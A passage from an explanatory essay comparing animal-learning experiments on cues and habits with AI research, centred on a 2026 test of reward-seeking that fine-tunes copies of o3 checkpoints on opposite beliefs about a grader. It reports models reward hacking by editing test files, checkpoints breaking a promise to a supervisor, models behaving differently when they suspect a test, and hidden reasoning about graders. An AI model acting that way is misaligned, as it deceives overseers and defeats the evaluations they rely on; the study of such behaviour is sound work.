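In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples, labelled 1 or 0, that fit two rules. In one task, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The label could stand for sentiment or topic, so the researchers tested the models on texts whose label would differ between the two rules, such as positive restaurant reviews.

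Both the original GPT-3 and the version trained to follow instructions were much more likely to use sentiment than topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a particular word. They differed on tasks with pairs of texts. In one such task, the models could use either whether the first text implied the second or a shallow cue, such as how many words the two shared. The original GPT-3 tended to use the shallow cue, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning.

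Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature in each pair. The table shows how often the instruction-trained version followed that feature on average.

| Change to the prompt | Followed the intended feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Contrary examples in half the prompt | 51.6% |
| An instruction naming the feature | 54.7% |
| Labels that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
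| An explanation after each example | 64.3% |

Making eight of the 16 examples contrary had less effect than adding a short explanation after each example. By contrast, in one of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, 10 contrary sentences out of 10,000 were enough to change the rule that the most heavily pretrained RoBERTa learned. Si and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt work partly by helping a model identify a task it has already learned. This would explain why meaningful labels raised the use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5% in one task but didn't help with word overlap, a much less familiar basis for labelling.

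A score near 50% on this test could mean that a model uses both features or neither, so it would help to add prompts in which only one feature predicts the label.

In a test about values, more recent models were no better at choosing the deeper of two cues. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues showed nine models a series of choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that was fair and wrote informally. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoided harm but wrote informally or one that was fair but wrote formally.

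The models made the choice that fitted the value in only 30% of trials, and every model was below 50%. The result was almost the same with 5, 20 or 40 examples, which makes sense because every example fitted both explanations. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

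These results are consistent with the preference for sentiment over punctuation, because sentiment is easy for a language model to detect, while the descriptions here only implied the values and stated the style more openly. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which values the options represented, the models matched them accurately, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in inferring the value from the choices. Following the style isn't always a mistake, since a real user might care about it. The nine models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, are well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

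### An attention rule that produces blocking

None of these prompt experiments tested whether learning one cue from early examples prevents a model from learning another from later ones. Qiao studied this in attention, the mechanism by which a language model retrieves information from earlier in its text. Some designs use linear attention, which keeps a running table of associations, S. Each new item has a key k, which serves as the cue, and a value v, which serves as the outcome. A variant called DeltaNet updates the table by

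new S = S + β × kᵀ(v − kS)

Here β is a learning rate and kS is the outcome the table already predicts from the cue. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Qiao shows that the update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with several outcomes learned at once.

For this rule, algebra gives a blocking index of 0.942 under Qiao's settings, close to the maximum of 1, if the pair of cues is exactly the sum of the two separate cues. When Qiao rescaled the pair, the index fell to 0.672. The index was zero for simple linear attention, which has no error term, and for softmax attention, the standard kind in large language models.

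Qiao then trained one-layer models to learn associations from their input and tested them for blocking, which they had never practised. The index was 0.084 for DeltaNet and 0.002 for simple linear attention. Qiao measured the direction of the output and not its strength, and a weakened response can still point in the same direction, so the DeltaNet score doesn't mean that the model had only a tenth of the predicted blocking. In a second test, Qiao combined the blocked cue with another cue that predicted a different outcome, and measured how much the blocked cue affected the response. The scores were 0.103 for DeltaNet, 0.017 for simple linear attention and 0.014 for softmax attention. Error correction therefore produced some blocking after training, but the amount depends on the measure.

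Qiao also designed an attention rule based on Pearce and Hall's theory, with a separate learning rate for each cue that depended on past errors. It gave no advantage, even in a task with both reliable and unreliable cues, where it scored 75.5% against DeltaNet's 75.9%.

These results are weak evidence about how deployed models behave. Qiao's trained models had one or two layers and learned artificial associations. A large model with softmax attention has many layers and can reason in words, so it might still infer that a second cue is redundant, much as Schmidt and De Houwer's instructed participants seem to have done. The results also cover only learning from a prompt. One cue could still block another during a softmax model's training, because gradient descent sets its weights. If developers replace softmax attention with an error-correcting kind, they should repeat their tests of learning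 from prompts, because the order of the examples could then matter in a new way.

### Another meaning of "blocked"

In some papers on training order, "blocked" means that a learner practises one group of related examples before moving on to the next, which is unrelated to Kamin's blocking effect. The opposite is "interleaved" practice, in which the examples are mixed. Russin and colleagues use "blocked" this way. Their networks learned to sort items into two categories, and saw either all 16 examples of one category before the other or all 32 in random order.

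Networks that learned only through their weights did better with mixed examples, because when the examples were grouped, learning the second category made them forget the first. Networks that had practised learning from examples in their input did better with grouped ones when a simple rule defined the categories. They had this advantage because Russin and colleagues had given them grouped examples during that practice. Neither result shows that one cue prevented learning about another.

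Another finding from the same experiments is closer to Kamin's. When a network could already work out the rule from the examples in its input, it made few errors, and further training barely changed its weights.

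## Testing for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs

The tests so far change what a learner can see. But two learners may respond identically to the same cues while expecting their actions to have different results. Psychologists study these expectations by changing the reward outside the task and then checking whether the trained action changes too.

### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then taught one group an aversion to the food it had earned by pressing, and a control group an aversion to the other food. They did this by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental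 Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. The control rats' aversion was about as strong, so having been ill can't explain the difference.

The test has to take place without food. If pressing the lever still delivered food, a rat could learn to stop simply because something unpleasant followed each press. Without food, the rat can only combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. A rat that keeps pressing seems to be responding to the lever regardless of the result, which psychologists call a habit.

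Long training can produce habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the main stage of training, some mice had two daily sessions and others had seven. Before each test, the mice had 45 minutes of free access to one of the flavours. The mice with two sessions pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one, while those with seven pressed about equally after both.

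But habits don't always form. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training, and that researchers have found it especially hard to produce habits in people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) found no effect of extra training among 107 students. They also reanalysed two earlier experiments that had devalued a food by letting people eat their fill of it. Apparent habits were more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, and these people may have kept pressing because they still wanted the food.

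A change in a reward's value can also affect one action and not another. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water, then made them ill once. The rats soon performed the second action less, but cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. So when an animal keeps acting as before, the experimenter has to ask whether it really values the reward less.

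### Motives that earn the same reward

Developers face a similar question about language models trained by reinforcement learning. During training, a grader, such as a set of automated tests or another model, scores the model. The model could earn a high score by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The company in the box-fetching example can separate colour from position by moving the boxes, but developers can't separate a grader's approval from the intended behaviour by moving objects.

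*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The term "grader" also covers evaluators and deployment monitors. An agent can earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking in this sense. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, but nothing suggests that it had any concept of a grader.

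The behavioral selection model is a way to predict which motivations training will favour. It treats a trained model as a collection of motivations, each of which gains influence if it would score well when controlling the model's behaviour during training. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes three families of motivation that could all score about as well as possible. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being reinforced or deployed. Schemers want something else in the long run, such as power, and score well so that training will not change them. The third family consists of patchworks of narrower motives that together earn full reward.

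Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests, and the tests are wrong in 2% of tasks. The model is skilled enough to act on any of these motivations.

| Motivation | Tests correct (98% of tasks) | Tests wrong (2% of tasks) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write what the user wants | Pass | Fail | 0.98 |
| Get a high score | Pass | Pass | 1.00 |
| Gain power later, and score well until then | Pass | Pass | 1.00 |
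| Write what the user wants, but cheat when the tests look wrong | Pass | Pass | 1.00 |

Only the intended motivation scores lower than the others, and it would tie with them if the tests were perfect. The other three earn the same reward, but Redwood Research suggests that a single goal for every task may have an advantage because training reinforces it on every task. It also suggests that scheming requires an extra step of reasoning, which might weaken if the model never uses it in training. But the intended motivation can survive despite its lower score if the model never happens to try cheating.

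### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI, published a test in July 2026 that separates the grader's wishes from everyone else's. In one version, it works like this:

1. Write two sets of documents about an invented world. In the first, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the second, the preferences are the other way round.
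2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences.
4. Compare how often the two copies write comprehensions.

The documents imitate memos, news articles, training manuals and other ordinary texts. Each copy trains on about 9,200 of them, half about the grader and half about the other party. The documents describe what each party rewards but never show an AI model responding to those rewards, because a copy could then imitate that model. Højmark and colleagues also used two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. None of the choices affects whether a program is correct, so little besides habit or someone's wishes would lead a model to choose one option over the other.

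The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

where the other party always has the opposite preference. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the other party. A gap of zero is ambiguous. The model may write from habit, it may give both parties equal weight, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs.

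The documents include the other party because early experiments changed beliefs about only one party at a time, which made their results ambiguous. In one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which an invented European Union law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to serve users could similarly infer that users like whatever the grader likes. This inference can't explain a positive gap when the documents say that users and the grader have conflicting preferences.

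Højmark and colleagues report most gaps in log-odds, converting each rate to log(rate / (1 − rate)). This keeps a gap from looking small just because a rate is near 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 59% is 0.36 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4.

They preferred this test to reading a model's written reasoning because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in training, reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

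### Checks on models with known targets

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version acted in favor of its own target. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents described a conflict between the grader and users.

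On three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model leaned further towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the sign of a single gap doesn't always identify the target, and changes between related models are more informative.

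The fine-tuning was meant to measure the models, but it also weakened their preference for their own targets. In a separate test of whose wishes they followed, the three versions chose their own target in 67% to 72% of trials before training on 20 million tokens of invented memos, and in 37% to 46% afterwards. The target was still the most common choice by a wide margin.

For a more independent check, Højmark and colleagues used two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to reward hack by editing the test files instead of solving the problems. The researchers measured how often these models, and the versions from before Redwood's training, followed the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops in the short Python tasks.

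| Average gap in favour of the grader | Original model | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that behavior. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi, which agrees with the table. But the invented grader and leadership belonged to OpenAI, and a model from another company, such as Kimi, may respond less to either. The figures also come from one style choice on one kind of task. The other two styles showed the same trend on these tasks, but Kimi's results were small or negative on a task about promises.

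### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3. The checkpoints were trained only to improve capabilities and had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. They ran the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

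The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest when the documents set the grader against any other party, while the average gap between two other parties changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap in favour of the first-named party grew.

| Parties in conflict | All 14 tasks | Coding tasks with an ethical dilemma | Only samples that correctly recalled a preference |
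|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 0.171 | 0.999 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.997 |
| Grader and European Union law | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 | 0.079 | 0.638 |
| Users and European Union law | 0.980 | 0.485 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI's leadership and European Union law | 0.835 | 0.527 | 0.598 |

The trend was clear on short Python tasks and on the task about promises, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the grader's influence probably fell relative to that of users. Even a highly probable change can be small. For example, the gap between users and European Union law almost certainly grew, but only a little.

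Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned only one copy for each setting, so these probabilities account for chance differences between samples from the same copies but not for differences between training runs. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, but any two of the five copies shared more than 80% of their documents. The results also come from only one o3 run, and another run with different tasks or graders might have changed the model less.

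### Promises and honesty

Another experiment used preferences about honesty instead of coding style. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but to get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

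| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The copies differed by 16 points at the early checkpoint and 78 at the late one, or about 0.7 and 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint followed what it believed the grader wanted in both directions. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it usually kept its word, even though the leadership in that invented world preferred a finished task. The gap was also larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one on a second task, which pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators.

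Believing that the grader rewarded finishing did not make the late checkpoint more dishonest, despite the 87% figure, because it had broken the promise almost as often before it read any documents. The opposite belief changed its behavior much more. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promises more prominent in general, regardless of which party they said wanted them. Both copies read about honesty, so this shouldn't create a gap between them, but it means neither copy's figure shows how the checkpoint would normally behave.

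### Changing the link instead of the reward

The document method resembles outcome devaluation in that the experimenter changes something outside the task, then tests the learner without letting it discover the consequences during the test. But Adams and Dickinson changed how much the rats wanted the food, not the link between pressing and food, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed would earn reward and kept the value of reward the same.

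A closer match is contingency degradation, in which an experimenter changes how an action affects the reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025), people pressed a key to earn coins. During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and waiting never did. In the test, the rate for pressing stayed the same, but waiting earned coins 90% of the time. In the first of three experiments, people pressed in about 90% of the available moments during training and in fewer than 40% during the test. They adjusted about equally after 6 and after 24 blocks of training. Unlike the models, they learned about the change by experiencing it.

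An agent may respond to a change in the link between an action and its outcome without responding to a change in the outcome's value. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which rats with damage to certain brain structures still reacted to devaluation but no longer to a changed contingency. A language model could show the opposite pattern, following new information about what a grader rewards while still pursuing high scores that no longer benefit it.

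More training also had opposite effects on Manusky and colleagues' mice and on o3. In a second test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless a mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. Overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. More training had made them less responsive to the consequences of pressing, whereas it made o3 more responsive to beliefs about its grader. This may be because the mice practised one action under one schedule, where a fixed habit works well, while a language model practises on many tasks that reward different actions, and attending to the grader helps in almost all of them.

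A devaluation test for a language model would try to make high scores worthless to the model without changing its beliefs about what the grader prefers. This might separate two kinds of reward-seeker that the document method can't distinguish: those that want approval for its own sake and those that want it for a further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. If both came to believe that scores no longer affected training, the second kind would have less reason to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues did not run such a test.

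Redwood Research discusses a related idea called an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated system, where it can do no harm. A model that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. A model that wants to be deployed should hold back. Getting the model to believe the offer is difficult. Redwood Research also warns that training models to pass these tests may only teach them to distrust such offers, or may favour models that want deployment, which are harder to detect.

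### Whether the beliefs come to mind

All the fine-tuned o3 checkpoints could correctly answer direct questions about who preferred what. But during the coding tasks they often did not mention these preferences, and when they did, they almost always mentioned the grader's. On the ten tasks that the researchers added to their original four, the late checkpoint mentioned the invented preferences in about 11% of its longest chains of reasoning, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint might have followed the grader more because it recalled the documents more often, without giving the grader more weight when it did.

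Højmark and colleagues addressed this by counting only samples whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The gap still very probably grew for every conflict involving the grader, as the last column of the earlier table shows. But on each of the ten added tasks, this rule kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, and on some tasks it kept none, so the remaining samples may be unusual.

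Remembering the grader's wishes may also be part of reward-seeking. One model with a known target, which was trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents saying that European Union law preferred comprehensions and that the leadership preferred loops. When asked what the law preferred, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. A copy given only the documents about the law answered correctly every time.

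This comparison has the same form as an overshadowing experiment, but the model had learned about the law. In many of its wrong answers, it stated both preferences correctly in its reasoning and then chose the answer that the leadership would like. Miller's comparator hypothesis similarly proposes that animals that seem not to have learned about a blocked cue have learned about it but don't express that knowledge in their behavior.

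Low recall also makes a small gap hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no gap in a new model, the model might be indifferent to its grader, or the belief might not have influenced its behaviour, as with the people who still wanted the food that was supposed to put them off.

### When a model recognizes the test

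Højmark and colleagues also tried an easier test, which was to state the conflicting preferences in the prompt. The o3 checkpoints again followed the grader's preferences, but the gaps did not consistently grow with training. With the preferences in the user's message, the late checkpoint had a larger gap than the early one when the grader conflicted with users (69 points versus 56), but a slightly smaller gap when the grader conflicted with OpenAI's leadership (48 versus 50). With the preferences in either of the other two parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

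The researchers' main explanation is that an explicit conflict between a grader and someone else looks like a test. In a few transcripts, a model wrote that it looked like one and then chose against the grader. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had been through safety training, wrote that the stated preference might be a trap. Its gaps in favour of the grader were 19 and 40 points with the preferences in the user's message, but fell to −9 and −5 when the researchers added a short label that made the task look like a hidden test.

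Clear cases like these were rare, and the late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which could have reduced its gaps. Højmark and colleagues' preference for the document method therefore rests partly on their expectation that reward-seeking would increase during training. The documents showed this increase and the prompts did not, which they count in the documents' favour. If reward-seeking had not increased, the prompts would have been the more accurate test. The checks on models with known targets are better evidence for the documents, because the researchers knew in advance what the answer should be. But prompts passed a similar check, recovering the target when the researchers instructed a model to please one party.

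Using documents to change a model's beliefs avoids the most obvious clue that it is being tested, since the task itself mentions no conflict. Højmark and colleagues had other models scan about 80,000 samples for signs that a model thought its new beliefs were part of a test, then read the most suspicious samples themselves. They found one case, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The scan left out the ten added tasks and could find only doubts that a model had written down.

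Some models released in 2026 appear to think about grading without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a published report on the model's testing. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. According to the June card for Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Such a model could also doubt an implanted belief without writing it down, and a search of its written reasoning would miss that doubt.

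## What a set of choices reveals about a goal

The box-fetching company could combine the methods described so far into one set of experiments. Nobody seems to have run the whole set on one kind of agent, but each part comes from published work. The paired choices come from maze experiments, the single-cue groups from work on image classifiers, and the two-stage groups from Kamin's experiments and their later controls.

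### Five tests of one robot

In training, the red box is always on the left and the blue box on the right. Suppose that every red box also carries a white delivery label, which nobody at the company has noticed. The company then puts the trained robot in five new kinds of room:

- **Colour against position:** a blue box on the left and a red one on the right.
- **Colour alone:** a red and a blue box stacked in the middle.
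- **Position alone:** two blue boxes side by side.
- **Both against one:** two red boxes side by side, so that only one is both red and on the left.
- **Neither:** two blue boxes stacked in the middle.

| What the robot does | Colour against position | Colour alone | Position alone | Both against one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues red | Red box | Red box | No preference | No preference | No preference |
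| Pursues left | Blue box | No preference | Left box | Left box | No preference |
| Values red and left, and adds the values | Depends on which it values more | Red box | Left box | Left box | No preference |
| Wants only a red box on the left | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Left box | Nothing |
| Drives a fixed route to the left | Blue box | Goes to the empty spot on the left | Left box | Left box | Goes to the empty spot on the left |
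| Pursues the label | Red box | Red box | No preference | No preference | No preference |

"No preference" means the robot brings each box about equally often or brings neither. In practice each cell is a frequency, so the company should run every test many times and count the trials in which the robot brings nothing, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents.

If the company ran only the first test and the robot brought the red box, three of the six rows would still fit that result. The second and third tests distinguish a robot that pursues only red from one that also values the left. The rooms with stacked boxes distinguish a robot that pursues left-hand boxes from one that has memorized a route, because only the robot with the memorized route drives to an empty spot.

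Two ties remain after all five tests. One is between the robot that pursues red and the robot that pursues the label, which make the same choices in every room. Moving the labels to the blue boxes would distinguish these two robots, but the company would first have to think of the labels as a possible goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that their maze agents' apparent preference for a colour came largely from a single colour channel, a cue that is similarly easy to overlook.

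The other tie involves a rule missing from the table: fetch the red box, and go left only if colour doesn't decide between the boxes. A robot with this rule would behave exactly like one that adds the two values and gives more weight to red. A detour test could distinguish them, because if the red box were far enough away, the robot that adds values might choose a nearby box on the left, while the robot with the strict rule would always fetch the red one.

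### What retraining adds

To study the training procedure, the company would add groups of robots trained in different ways. The last column of the table gives invented results from the position-alone test, averaged over many robots.

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Went left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | None | Usual rooms | 70% |
| Colour only | None | Red box on either side | 50% |
| Position only | None | Left box, of either colour | 95% |
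| Colour first | Red box on either side | Usual rooms | 55% |
| Size first | Larger box, of either colour, on either side | Usual rooms, with boxes of equal size | 70% |

Robots trained on position alone go left more often than robots trained on both cues, so colour has overshadowed position. The colour-first robots go left less often than the size-first robots, so the earlier training on colour has blocked position. The colour-only group shows whether the robots favour one side without being trained on position. If those robots had gone left 65% of the time, the company would have to compare the other groups with 65% instead of 50%. The differences between groups would help the company choose a training order that gives the intended cue more influence.

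### Counting agents instead of trials

A thousand tests of one robot give a precise estimate of that robot's preference but almost no information about how much robots differ. For questions about the training procedure, the sample size is the number of separately trained robots.

Suppose the company trains ten robots with different seeds and eight prefer red to left. The 95% confidence interval for the share of robots trained this way that would prefer red is about 44% to 97%, so the procedure might produce such robots slightly less than half the time or almost always. If 80 out of 100 robots prefer red, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

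Comparisons between groups need large samples too. If eight of ten robots prefer red in one group and five of ten in another, randomly splitting the same 20 robots into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. With 80 of 100 and 50 of 100, a random split would do so less than once in 10,000 times. Rare preferences are even harder to rule out. If none of ten robots has a dangerous preference, the interval for its frequency still extends to 31%, and testing 100 robots without finding it lowers that limit to 3.6%.

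Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train large samples of agents because they simplified their maze, which cut one training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. At those rates, training 100 agents takes about 67 hours instead of 4,000. The researchers consider such experiments infeasible on frontier AI models. They also warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold for another trained in the same way with a different seed.

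Developers can still use part of the design when a model is too expensive to retrain. They can run all the tests on the finished model, provided it doesn't recognize them as tests. They can also fine-tune copies of it on cues in different orders, as Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of o3 on different beliefs. This shows how later training affects that model, but the copies will probably vary less than separately trained models would. The single-cue groups have to start without knowledge of the other cue, so developers usually have to train small models from scratch and hope the results carry over to larger ones.

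A company that deploys one model may not need the missing groups. It most urgently needs to know what that model will do, and it can test the model directly.

### Why choices don't single out one goal

Even with unlimited retraining, there is an argument that no set of choices can identify an agent's goal:

1. An experimenter can run only finitely many tests.
2. For any finite set of tests, many goals agree on all of them and disagree elsewhere.
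3. Some different rewards produce the same behaviour however long the experimenter watches.
4. Therefore the agent's choices cannot single out one goal.

The first two premises are true but apply to every prediction from experience. "Fetch red until 2030 and blue afterwards" fits all the company's tests, just as "falls until 2030" fits every dropped stone. People reject such rules because they are needlessly complicated. This is usually reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about the robot that the tests haven't shown to be true.

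The third premise is a mathematical result. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible when an observer has unlimited data of a given kind. One way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour has been known since the 1990s. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for states that end the task, and sets

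new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor for each step of delay. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the robot originally earns 1 for delivering a red box and nothing else. Let Φ be 0.5 while it holds a red box and 0 otherwise. The new reward is then 0.45 for picking up the box and 0.5 for delivering it. If the robot delivers the box one step after picking it up, its discounted total is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as the original reward gives. If it drops the box instead, it loses 0.5, and its total is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.

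The second reward seems to describe a robot that likes holding red boxes, but the same actions are best under both rewards in every room, so no test of choices could tell them apart. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the robot's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues likewise argue that identifying a reward uniquely is often unnecessary, because all the rewards that fit may lead to the same outcome.

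Other ambiguities do matter. Suppose a machine gives the robot a red or a blue box with equal probability whenever it presses a button. The robot gets its reward when it receives the box. One robot values red at 1 and blue at 0, and another has the opposite values. Pressing the button is worth 0.5 on average to both, so they press it equally readily. If the company resets the machine to give only red boxes, pressing becomes worth 1 to the first robot and 0 to the second.

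Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action has different effects in two environments, knowing exactly how much an agent values each action in the first can leave its average reward for that action in the second completely undetermined. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

### Unknown beliefs

An agent's choices can be hard to predict even when its goal is known, because they also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a competent agent that always takes the action it expects to be best. They assume that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training, then ask what it will do when something changes.

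In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on a patient's blood pressure. The company then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the disease fit everything observed so far but disagree about these patients:

| Model inside the AI | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 | Choice |
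|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The observers know that the AI's goal is good outcomes, but they can't predict which treatment it will choose because they don't know which model it has learned. In this example, the data narrow the advantage of treatment 1 only to between −40 and +80 percentage points.

Sometimes the data are enough. For a choice between two treatments, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is

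share with the fixed blood pressure and a good outcome on treatment 1 + share with the fixed blood pressure and a bad outcome on treatment 0 − 1

In the example, the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, which gives −0.4. If most observed patients already had that blood pressure, the shares could be 0.8 and 0.7. Treatment 1 would be better by at least 0.5 under every model that fits, so the observers could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action remains. Ruling out the dangerous action may be enough for safety.

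Likewise, the company learns more from testing the robot in rooms like those where it will work than in strange rooms that separate the cues neatly, because the robot's beliefs are less likely to change between the test and the job.

### Choosing the tests and ranking the answers

An experimenter who can design new environments can learn more about an agent's goal than one who only watches. According to Arghal and colleagues, such an experimenter could in principle identify the goal if the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and adapts perfectly to new environments, but they think agents based on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Experimenters also rarely have every environment available. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that with a limited set, the most anyone could learn is what the agent does in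 each environment in that set, so the practical problem is to choose the few that reveal most.

The company doesn't need to eliminate every conceivable goal. It can list the plausible ones and rank them. Suppose a robot that pursues red brings the red box in 90% of conflict rooms, allowing for accidents, and a robot that pursues left does so in 10%. If the robot brings the red box in four rooms out of five, the odds in favour of "pursues red" over "pursues left" rise by a factor of

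(0.9/0.1)⁴ × (0.1/0.9) = 729

The company would have to be very confident in "pursues left" beforehand to believe it afterwards. It can base its starting odds on how quickly robots learn each cue alone. Brown and Young's results support this approach, because scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted most of the others.

This answers the argument from finitely many tests well enough for most purposes, but it doesn't help with a goal that isn't on the list. "Pursues red" and "pursues the label" give the same probability to every result in the five tests, so a million more rooms like these wouldn't change their relative odds. The method can also rank one goal far above the rest when every goal on the list is wrong. The best protection is to keep some tests out of the ranking, including some designed by a person unfamiliar with the list, and check whether the top-ranked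 goal predicts their results. If it doesn't, the company should look for another cue.

### Whether the goal depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness can't reveal an objective property of an agent. In their view, it shows only how well the agent fits a model chosen by the observer, who also chooses which goals to consider and how finely to divide them.

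They support this with more variations on their mouse-and-cheese example. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random may look the same. A mouse may also find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. Whether its goal should be called "cheese" or "yellow things" then depends partly on what else is in its environment.

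Cue experiments are open to this objection, because the company chose to describe its rooms by colour and position. But that choice doesn't determine which box the robot brings, so some descriptions predict the robot's behaviour better than others. If the company puts a label on a blue box and the robot stops fetching red ones, "pursues red" was a poor description.

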